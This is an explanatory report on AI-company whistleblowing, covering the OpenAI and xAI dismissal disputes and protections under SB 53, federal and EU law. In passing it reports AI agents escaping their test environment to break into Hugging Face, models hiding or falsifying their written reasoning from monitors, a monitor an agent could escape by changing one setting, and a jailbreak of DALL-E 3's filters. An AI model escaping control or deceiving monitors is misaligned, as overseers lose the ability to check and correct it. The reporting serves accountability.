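The Spokesman-Review reported in *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* that neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to requests for comment. Kim is seeking damages, and he filed three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity would especially hurt the company. Neither fact makes his account false, but a court will need other evidence to support it.

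Kim doesn't blame Musk for the dismissal. He says Musk wanted proper safety testing and Ba ignored him. If so, the warnings stopped with one manager and didn't reach a chief executive who might have acted on them. The complaint also alleges that Ba misrepresented a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid tests required by EU law, and that Musk eventually had to intervene.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the break-in that its agents had escaped their test environment. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a company culture that, in his view, puts growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered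 the public*.

The difference between "ignored" and "missed" matters here. If employees noticed the signs and managers did nothing, OpenAI suppressed a warning. If nobody noticed, its monitoring was defective, and better treatment of reporters would not have helped because there was no report. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, which suggests that its leaders missed the signs, though lower-level staff may have seen them. Internal messages and alert logs could show whether they did, if the case gets far enough for both sides to exchange documents.

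The complaint also says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number comes close to an admission, but it doesn't show how many cases occurred before July or what managers did about them. If many occurred earlier, the next question is whether staff had begun to treat them as routine, as the shuttle engineers did with damaged O-rings.

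OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

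The 24 November Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes employees' opinions and fears, citing more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful models, and some want the companies to stop training new models. Employees said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

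An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when that hurts its own interests. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work. Neither spokesperson directly addressed the fear about profits.

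Mills describes an argument inside the companies, so at least some employees are speaking up. Much of the argument is over decisions, such as whether to train a more powerful model at all, rather than defects. But sources did report one defect, saying that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Engineers could test this claim. If it is true, a safeguard that depends on reading a model's written reasoning doesn't work as intended.

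### Which reports led to a fix

Boisjoly had warned of a catastrophe in plain language six months before the Challenger launch, and Thiokol had set up a task force on the seals, but the launch still went ahead. He later told the presidential commission that on the night before the launch, the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that flying was unsafe. They had a worrying pattern but no proof, so they lost the argument.

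NASA handled a similar question differently in 2009. A piece of a valve had broken off during a shuttle flight the previous November, and engineers feared that a fragment could rupture a hydrogen line on the next flight. They disagreed openly about the risk at a February review that lasted more than twelve hours. As in the earlier case, the engineers knew less than they wanted to, but this time the managers postponed the launch because nobody could yet show that the valves were safe. Engineers then found a way to inspect the parts for tiny cracks, and the shuttle flew safely on 15 March.

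At General Motors, no committee had to make a decision, so nobody had to prove anything. The engineer who quietly improved the switch in 2006 fixed the defect in new cars, but he kept the old part number, which made it much harder for colleagues to discover why the older cars were dangerous. An unrecorded fix can therefore leave the people already at risk worse off than an open argument would. The evidence that finally ended the deadlock came from outside the company, through a lawsuit, which supports keeping outside routes open when a company has had years to act.

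Whether a report gets a defect fixed also depends on the size of the repair. Los Angeles airport could enlarge a painted X by itself soon after an alert from NASA, but changing the approach to Teterboro would affect several airports and the traffic between them. An employee reporting a defect that needs a large repair can sometimes pick out a small step that one person can approve. At the invented company, retraining the model might take months and need several executives to agree, but a single manager can have someone open 40 log files this afternoon.

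People write case studies about disasters and notable successes, so these examples can't show how often a report works. They do suggest that the report about the missing runs has a good chance of working if it reaches somebody who can postpone the launch and who treats the 40 runs as failures until the logs show otherwise. If it goes to a committee that will "keep an eye on the issue", the model will probably launch on Friday with a published failure rate of 2.2%.

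## What the law protects

The employee in the invented case could report the missing runs to somebody who can postpone the launch and still be fired for it. Most US technology companies employ people at will, so the employee is protected only if a specific law forbids the dismissal. These laws differ on who may report, to whom and about what. In California, an employed engineer who tests AI models for biological weapons risks has more protection than a contractor doing the same work. This section is general information, not legal advice, and anyone planning to rely on it for a serious report should see a lawyer first.

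### Whom California's SB 53 covers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to "frontier developers", which the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, but only large ones must run an anonymous reporting channel.

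SB 53 itself protects only a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents are severe, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures somebody. An engineer who tests whether a model helps people make weapons should qualify. A product designer who happens to see the results probably doesn't. A company can still treat all its staff as covered. AIWI thinks OpenAI may do so, because OpenAI's policy doesn't limit who can use the anonymous channel for SB 53 reports.

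Contractors fall outside the definition. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 lists their removal among the bill's amendments. Outside testers hired by AI companies to look for defects therefore can't rely on the law when they find one.

Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can either display a notice at work and give new and remote staff an equivalent, or send a written notice every year that each employee acknowledges. An employee who has acknowledged a written notice has some evidence that the company considers them covered.

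### What a reporter in California must believe

A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the report reveals at least one of two things:

- The company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, and the danger comes from a catastrophic risk.
- The company has violated SB 53's rules on transparency.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as damage.

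Proving a violation of the transparency rules is often easier. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models. So an employee who reports that the company skipped a test required by its framework doesn't have to show that anybody was in danger.

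Employees outside the safety teams can report these violations too. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older and more general law that SB 53 leaves intact, protects employees who report a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or to someone with authority at work. The product designer is therefore protected when reporting a misleading safety claim, but not when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule.

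### The missing runs under SB 53

Suppose the 400 runs tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons. If the company publishes a failure rate of 2.2% and the real rate is 12%, it has probably made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that knew nothing of the 40 runs might escape liability. If its launch committee had read the employee's report and the company published 2.2% anyway, it would find it much harder to rely on that exception.

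Five days before the launch, however, the company has published nothing. SB 53 protects a report that the developer "has violated" the transparency rules, and the employee would be warning about a violation that hasn't happened yet. They could argue that the company has already broken its own framework, if the framework requires complete results before anyone approves a launch. They could also argue that 40 unexplained failures amount to a specific and substantial danger, but that is hard to show while all 40 might be crashes. The employee's legal position is therefore weakest before the launch, when a report could do the most good. A court might still interpret the law in the employee's favor, since SB 53 directs judges to read it liberally.

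Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who refuses a manager's order to sign off the 2.2% figure, if signing it off would break the law.

The result changes with the subject of the test and the kind of defect:

| Defect the employee reports | Does SB 53 protect a covered employee? |
|---|---|
| Missing runs in a biological weapons test, after the company publishes the 2.2% | Probably, as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk |
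| The same runs, before publication | Uncertain |
| Missing runs in a test of medical advice | Almost certainly not, because bad medical advice isn't one of the three kinds of incident |
| A monitor that an agent can escape by changing one setting | Probably, if the company's published framework promises that monitoring |
| An image generator that produces violent or sexualised pictures | No, for the same reason as medical advice |

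An employee who works on medical advice may still have some protection. If the company advertises a false failure rate to customers, it may break consumer protection law, and section 1102.5 would then cover a report about the advertising.

### Where a report in California can go

SB 53 lists four recipients for protected reports: the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The employee's manager clearly qualifies. A compliance officer may not count as a covered employee, because managing complaints isn't obviously the same as managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who doesn't mind being identified could remove the doubt by sending the same report to their manager.

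Journalists, the public and outside evaluators such as METR aren't on the list. Omitting evaluators is awkward because AI companies now give some of them desks and invite staff to talk to them. California's Office of Emergency Services is missing too, although it accepts reports of critical safety incidents from the public. An employee who writes to that office would have to rely for protection on section 1102.5, which covers reports to government agencies but only about suspected breaches of the law.

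California's attorney general can pass an employee's report to other state bodies or the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The report is exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist or competitor can't obtain it with a records request. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymized annual summary of these reports.

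SB 53 bans any policy or agreement that prevents a covered employee from making disclosures protected by SB 53 or section 1102.5. A clause like the one in OpenAI's former exit agreements therefore couldn't stop an employee from writing to the attorney general, but it might still stop them from talking to a newspaper, since SB 53 doesn't protect that.

### The anonymous channel and its deadlines

*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes SB 53 overall but praises it for protecting internal reports and giving employees a secure channel. The law requires large developers to let covered employees anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Developers must update the employee each month on the investigation and the actions taken in response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's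 officers and directors, except any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

The directors see both the complaint and the company's answer, and can judge whether the answer is adequate. But a monthly update doesn't help someone with five days until a launch, and SB 53 sets no shorter deadline for urgent reports.

The channel also has a lower threshold than the ban on retaliation. Employees can use it if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation, but are protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" for that belief. If a court takes good faith to mean only sincerity, someone with an honest hunch and little evidence could use the channel but have no protection if the company identified them.

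### If the company retaliates

An employee who sues must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment, though it doesn't have to be the main reason. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons unconnected with the report. This second step would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, whom the company accuses of mishandling sensitive information. An employee who copies files to a private laptop may give the company such a reason.

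A court can also block the punishment while the case continues. It must consider whether leaving the punishment in place would frighten other employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the court's order. An employee who wins can recover reasonable lawyers' fees. SB 53's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply to large developers that break the transparency rules, so a company that misses its monthly updates doesn't risk one. Only the attorney general can seek these fines.

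These rules would help with what Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider the central problem, proving retaliation. Their paper, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Under SB 53, once an employee shows a link between her concerns and her dismissal, the company must prove its explanation. But the law probably wouldn't have covered this case, because child safety is not by itself a catastrophic risk.

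### Federal law and the Digital Realty ruling

No US federal law protects AI employees simply for reporting that a model is dangerous. The best-known federal protections concern fraud on investors, and they are less useful to someone who reports only inside the company.

In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), a company dismissed an executive who had reported suspected breaches of securities law to senior managers but not to the SEC. The Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act still protects employees of listed companies who report investor fraud to a supervisor, but they have only 180 days to file a complaint and can't get the double back pay that Dodd-Frank offers.

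Neither law would do much to protect an employee who reported the missing runs. Both would apply if the company had used the 2.2% figure to mislead investors, but a wrong number in a launch review is not securities fraud by itself.

Federal limits on confidentiality agreements can protect some employees who take a safety concern to the SEC. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones, which matters because several AI developers are or have been privately held. But an employee whose safety concern has nothing to do with investors can't rely on it.

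The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers a wider range of subjects. It protects people from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. The employee could therefore show a lawyer the test report to find out whether it describes a violation. This immunity would not cover posting the report online.

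### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A bill in Congress, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would cover much more. Three senators from each party introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it would protect current and former employees and contractors. They could report to a regulator, law enforcement, a member of Congress, a supervisor or anyone at the company with authority to deal with the problem, but the bill doesn't list the press either.

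The U.S. Senate bill applies to security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, breaches of federal law, and "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. It doesn't require a possible death toll of 50 or a link to weapons, so the test of medical advice could qualify. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that someone making a report wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

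The words "failure to appropriately respond" could still leave an employee's first report unprotected. When the employee first notices the 40 missing runs, no manager knows about them, so nobody has yet failed to respond. The employee's case would be stronger after a manager had dismissed the report. Congress could fix this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

An employee would start with a complaint to the Department of Labor and could go to court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. An employee who won would get their job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

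The bill has not become law. Senator Chuck Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). The bill has sponsors from both parties, which should help it survive the change, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

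Another bill could weaken employees' existing protections. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal rules, according to the office of one of the lawmakers behind it (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Protection for California's employees would then depend on whether Congress preserved the state's whistleblower rules or wrote equivalent ones.

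### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are state laws on frontier AI safety. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without the whistleblower section of an earlier draft. Both states' general whistleblower laws are a better place to start for an employee with a safety defect to report.

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report a practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Former employees and many contractors have the same protection. An employee in New York who reported the missing runs in the test of medical advice would have a better case than one in California, if the danger was specific enough. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, but there are exceptions, such as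 when the danger is imminent and serious.

Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025. Its Whistleblower Act protects an employee who believes in good faith that the employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. The employee can take this concern to a supervisor or a government agency.

### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. National laws put it into effect, so the details vary between countries. To be protected, the person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law in a field the directive covers.

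Since 2 August 2026 these fields have included the EU's AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm to public health or safety. If the 400 runs were part of a required evaluation, leaving out 40 without a reason could breach the Act. The biological weapons test more clearly falls under this requirement, while the medical advice test would do so only if the errors could cause large-scale harm.

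The directive covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have already happened or are "very likely to occur", so an employee in the EU doesn't have to wait for the company to publish the wrong number, though an employee in California might have to.

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and say what they have done about it within three months of acknowledging it. An employee can also go straight to a public authority and keep the same protection. If the employer then punishes them, it must prove it had another justified reason.

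The directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances:

- The employee has already reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- The employee has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage.
- The employee has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or stand little chance of working, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

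With five days left, the employee can't wait months for an authority to act. Evidence that the model really fails 12% of the time in a biological weapons test might justify a public warning about imminent danger. Forty unexplained runs probably wouldn't justify one, because somebody could still check the logs and find that all 40 were crashes.

Confidentiality agreements don't override these rights. An employee who reports under the directive isn't liable for breaking such an agreement if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This protection doesn't cover a separate crime, such as hacking into a system to get the evidence.

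The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it anonymously to report suspected breaches in any official EU language and to answer the office's questions. An employee in San Francisco could use the tool to report a model sold in Europe, but if their US employer fired them, they probably couldn't rely on EU law to get their job back.

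### Recipients and protection compared

| Recipient | California | US federal law | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal investigator | Yes, for a suspected violation, or a catastrophic danger if the reporter is a covered employee | Only on certain subjects, such as investor fraud at a listed company | Yes, for a suspected breach of EU law in a field the directive covers |
| Anonymous internal channel | Large developers must provide one | Listed companies must provide one for accounting complaints | Companies with 50 or more workers need a channel, but each country decides whether it must accept anonymous reports |
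| Public authority | Yes, with the same limits as for a manager | Yes, on certain subjects, such as securities violations reported to the SEC | Yes, including the AI Office, without an internal report first |
| Outside evaluator | No | No general protection | Only if the company uses the evaluator as its reporting channel |
| Press or public | No | No general protection | Only in the limited circumstances above |

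California's SB 53, federal law and the EU directive don't reliably protect an employee who reports a serious defect that breaks no law. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice in 12% of tests, the company has made no public claim about it, and no regulation sets a limit. The danger isn't catastrophic as SB 53 defines the term, federal law doesn't address the subject, and the EU directive requires a breach of law. Lawmakers could close this gap by adopting a standard that New York and Illinois already use, which protects reports of a substantial and specific danger.

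Until they do, an employee who finds such a defect should compare it with what the company has promised. Its published safety framework, marketing and statements to regulators may contain claims that the defect makes false, and a false claim is more likely to break a law than the defect itself. A lawyer can then judge whether the report should describe a misleading claim as well as a danger, since that may determine whether the law protects the employee.

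## When disclosure is careless

In California, the law may protect an employee who tells the attorney general about a dangerous model, but not one who tells a reporter the same thing. This legal protection doesn't determine whether a disclosure is careful. A lawful report can do needless harm, for example by including a customer's medical details, and a warning can avoid such harm even if no law protects it.

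A disclosure is careless if the employee could have given the same warning, in time to be useful, while doing less damage. Five questions help to find out whether a less damaging version existed:

1. Who receives it? The best recipient can check the warning or act on it. A post on social media reaches many people who can do neither, and perhaps a few who would exploit the defect.
2. How much detail does the warning need? In the invented case, the launch committee needs to know which 40 runs are missing. A journalist needs to know only that the failure rate leaves out unexplained failures.
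3. What does it expose? Trade secrets help competitors, personal data can hurt a colleague or customer, and a working attack helps criminals. Some of this harm is reversible. A company can change a leaked password in minutes, but nobody can take back instructions for making a pathogen.
4. Did the employee try the internal routes, or were they plainly useless? A route is plainly useless if everyone on it already knows about the defect and has decided to do nothing, or if somebody on it would probably destroy the evidence. Expecting a manager to be annoyed isn't enough.
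5. How urgent is the danger? If the launch is an hour away, an employee can reasonably skip a compliance office that takes two days to reply.

Urgency can justify warning more people about a defect, but rarely disclosing more detail. Even an hour before a launch, an employee could warn that a test using prompts about biological weapons was unreliable without publishing those prompts.

Company rules are relevant to whether a disclosure is careless, but they don't decide it, because a company can forbid a harmless disclosure. Cases are hardest when the employee and the company disagree about what the employee disclosed, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

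### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni the week before. Korbak had worked on the safety team, and Wang and Balesni on alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

The dispute grew out of a technical question about "chain of thought", the reasoning that many current models write out as they work and that people can read for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper that argued for preserving people's ability to monitor this reasoning. In the summer of 2026, some AI developers were discussing designs that could reason for longer while writing less of it down. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid these designs. The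 Wall Street Journal reports that Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

Meanwhile, METR was working at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Greenblatt was under contract to help read the logs. Korbak was METR's main technical contact. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned that METR would get too little access.

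On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the three had set these chats to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

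OpenAI's stated reason is that the three researchers broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its research leaders also claimed, in a statement reproduced by Financial Express, a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and promised to stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that the three had broken its policies more than once and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

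The researchers call these reasons a pretext, though each describes a different conversation:

- Korbak says a manager told him orally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
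- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He acknowledges sending Greenblatt his proposal, but says he first removed company secrets and had OpenAI's authorisation to discuss it with him.
- Wang says OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had needed the access for earlier work, asked the company to remove it almost a year before, and then opened a sensitive message by mistake. She says she reported this immediately and told nobody what the message contained.

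All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, asking the company to preserve its ability to monitor models, support open discussion between its safety researchers and others, and keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators. They also wanted clear rules for working with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", according to thezvi, a blog by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI answered publicly the next morning. By then one of its research leaders had already told staff that the company "strongly"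 agreed with the recommendations, so the main remaining dispute is over why three people lost their jobs.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and requested answers by 13 November.

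The lawmakers' letter relies largely on press reports, so it adds little new evidence about the dismissals. The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report of a different warning, in which two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If this is accurate, internal reporting at OpenAI failed even though the warning reached the right people.

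The signatories could not compel an answer in October, because Republicans controlled the House. When Democrats take over in January 2027, their committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas.

### What outsiders can judge about the dismissals

Neither side seems to dispute that Korbak exchanged Signal messages with Greenblatt, that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal for this, or that Wang opened an email meant for an executive. Everyone also accepts that the researchers had pressed safety concerns inside the company.

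The public doesn't know what information OpenAI thinks they mishandled, so it can't judge whether that information was confidential or whether Balesni's authorisation covered it. It also doesn't know who spoke to The Information. It is especially unclear what OpenAI objected to in Wang's case, because a company spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. On the public facts, Wang disclosed nothing, so the test for careless disclosure doesn't apply to her.

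A company can use a real breach of its rules as a pretext for dismissing someone. Korbak says Silicon Valley treats disappearing messages as a "basic security best practice". If many OpenAI employees use Signal for work and the company dismissed only those who criticised it, the rule was real but breaking it was probably not why they were dismissed. Records of how OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same rule would be more informative than another statement from either side. OpenAI has said that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals.

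The disappearing messages don't show that anyone leaked. Limiting what a thief can read on a stolen phone is a good reason to use them for private conversations. But an employee who uses them to discuss work with an outsider also destroys the best evidence of having been careful. If Balesni and Korbak sent Greenblatt nothing secret, the deleted messages might have proved it.

One difficulty is that the safety concern and the trade secret overlapped almost entirely. Anyone worried that a new design would hide a model's reasoning had to know something about the design, so a leak about it would cast suspicion on the people who had objected. Investigators could have suspected them in good faith, but the overlap would also make a leak inquiry a convenient way to remove them.

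OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to give the press details, but not a reason to withhold them from the researchers, who already know what they did. thezvi suggests the company may have become more guarded after it gave the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner a specific reason for his dismissal, which made it look worse. He also reports that most outsiders who discussed the three researchers' case believed them because of OpenAI's record. That record justifies asking for proof, but it doesn't show what was in a deleted message. OpenAI could let an independent lawyer examine the evidence and publish only a conclusion, without exposing secrets.

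If Balesni's account is accurate, he passes most of the test. He says he raised the matter with senior people at work before sending an edited proposal to one expert. Using Signal is harder to defend. An agreement between companies takes months to negotiate, so urgency didn't require an unapproved app, and Korbak could already reach Greenblatt through OpenAI's Slack. If OpenAI is right that they passed on secrets, the disclosure was careless whatever app they used, because they could have argued against a type of design without revealing how a particular model works.

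### Aschenbrenner, Jones and Coxon

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, also over an alleged leak. He gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and he gave it to board members after a serious security incident. He says the company formally warned him for doing so. It later fired him over a different document, which set out ideas for future safety measures and which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. Aschenbrenner says he removed sensitive details first, and that when he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. OpenAI has said that his security concerns didn't lead to his dismissal.

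Giving the memo to the board wasn't careless. Directors are supposed to oversee the executives, and the information never left the company. Sharing the other document is harder to defend. He wanted feedback and wasn't warning anyone about a danger, so he could have waited for permission. Any secret it revealed was small, because OpenAI had publicly announced in 2023 that it wanted to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years.

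Later events make his memo look more reasonable and OpenAI's fear of leaks more understandable. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on prosecutors' unproven charge that he hid a recording device in an executive conference room. According to Reuters, a court filing describes the engineer's regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI venture.

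In December 2023, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones found a way around some of the safeguards on DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did. He went to members of Congress in January 2024, then to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March. Microsoft said his technique didn't get past the filters in its own products, but within days of press coverage that month, it blocked several of the prompts he had complained about.

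Jones's public warnings exposed little, because many of his examples came from ordinary prompts that a user, or a child, might type by accident. Keeping these examples secret would have protected nobody, since the product was already on sale.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September 2026 was the most public of these disclosures and probably the least revealing. He told The Wall Street Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in had shocked him, and he resigned days later. The Free Press Journal reports that he didn't want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI. Press accounts of his warning describe a judgement about danger but mention no confidential information.

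| | Balesni, by his own account | Aschenbrenner's planning document, by his own account | Jones | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | One outside researcher | Three outside researchers | Microsoft and OpenAI, then the public and the authorities | The public |
| Detail | A proposal without company secrets | A plan without the details he considered sensitive | The kinds of harmful pictures and some prompts | His view of the danger |
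| What it could expose | Model designs, if he missed something | OpenAI's planning dates | Little | Nothing reported |
| Internal routes | Used | He showed it to colleagues, but had no clear permission to share it | Used first | Unclear from press accounts |
| Urgency | Months | Low | High, because customers were using the product | Disputed |

Jones did best on this test because he told more people only after a narrower warning had failed. His weakest step was the LinkedIn letter, which came about two weeks after he found the flaw.

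Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that far more employees should speak out, by objecting loudly and sometimes by resigning and going public. He says that events may move too fast for legislation and that companies are afraid of losing talent. Coxon's resignation gives this some support, since Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed slowing development soon afterwards. However, they had other reasons to do so that summer, including the break-in.

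Wiblin's advice fits objections to a company's direction much better than reports of a defect. An employee who resigns in protest over the missing runs gives up access to the logs and to the people who could explain them.

### Agreed access for outside evaluators

Balesni and Aschenbrenner both had to judge for themselves what they could safely tell an outsider. A company can reduce this guesswork by choosing evaluators in advance, bringing them inside, and telling staff what they may share.

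Anthropic announced such an agreement with METR on 15 October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The company wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, desks, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly challenge these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

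METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

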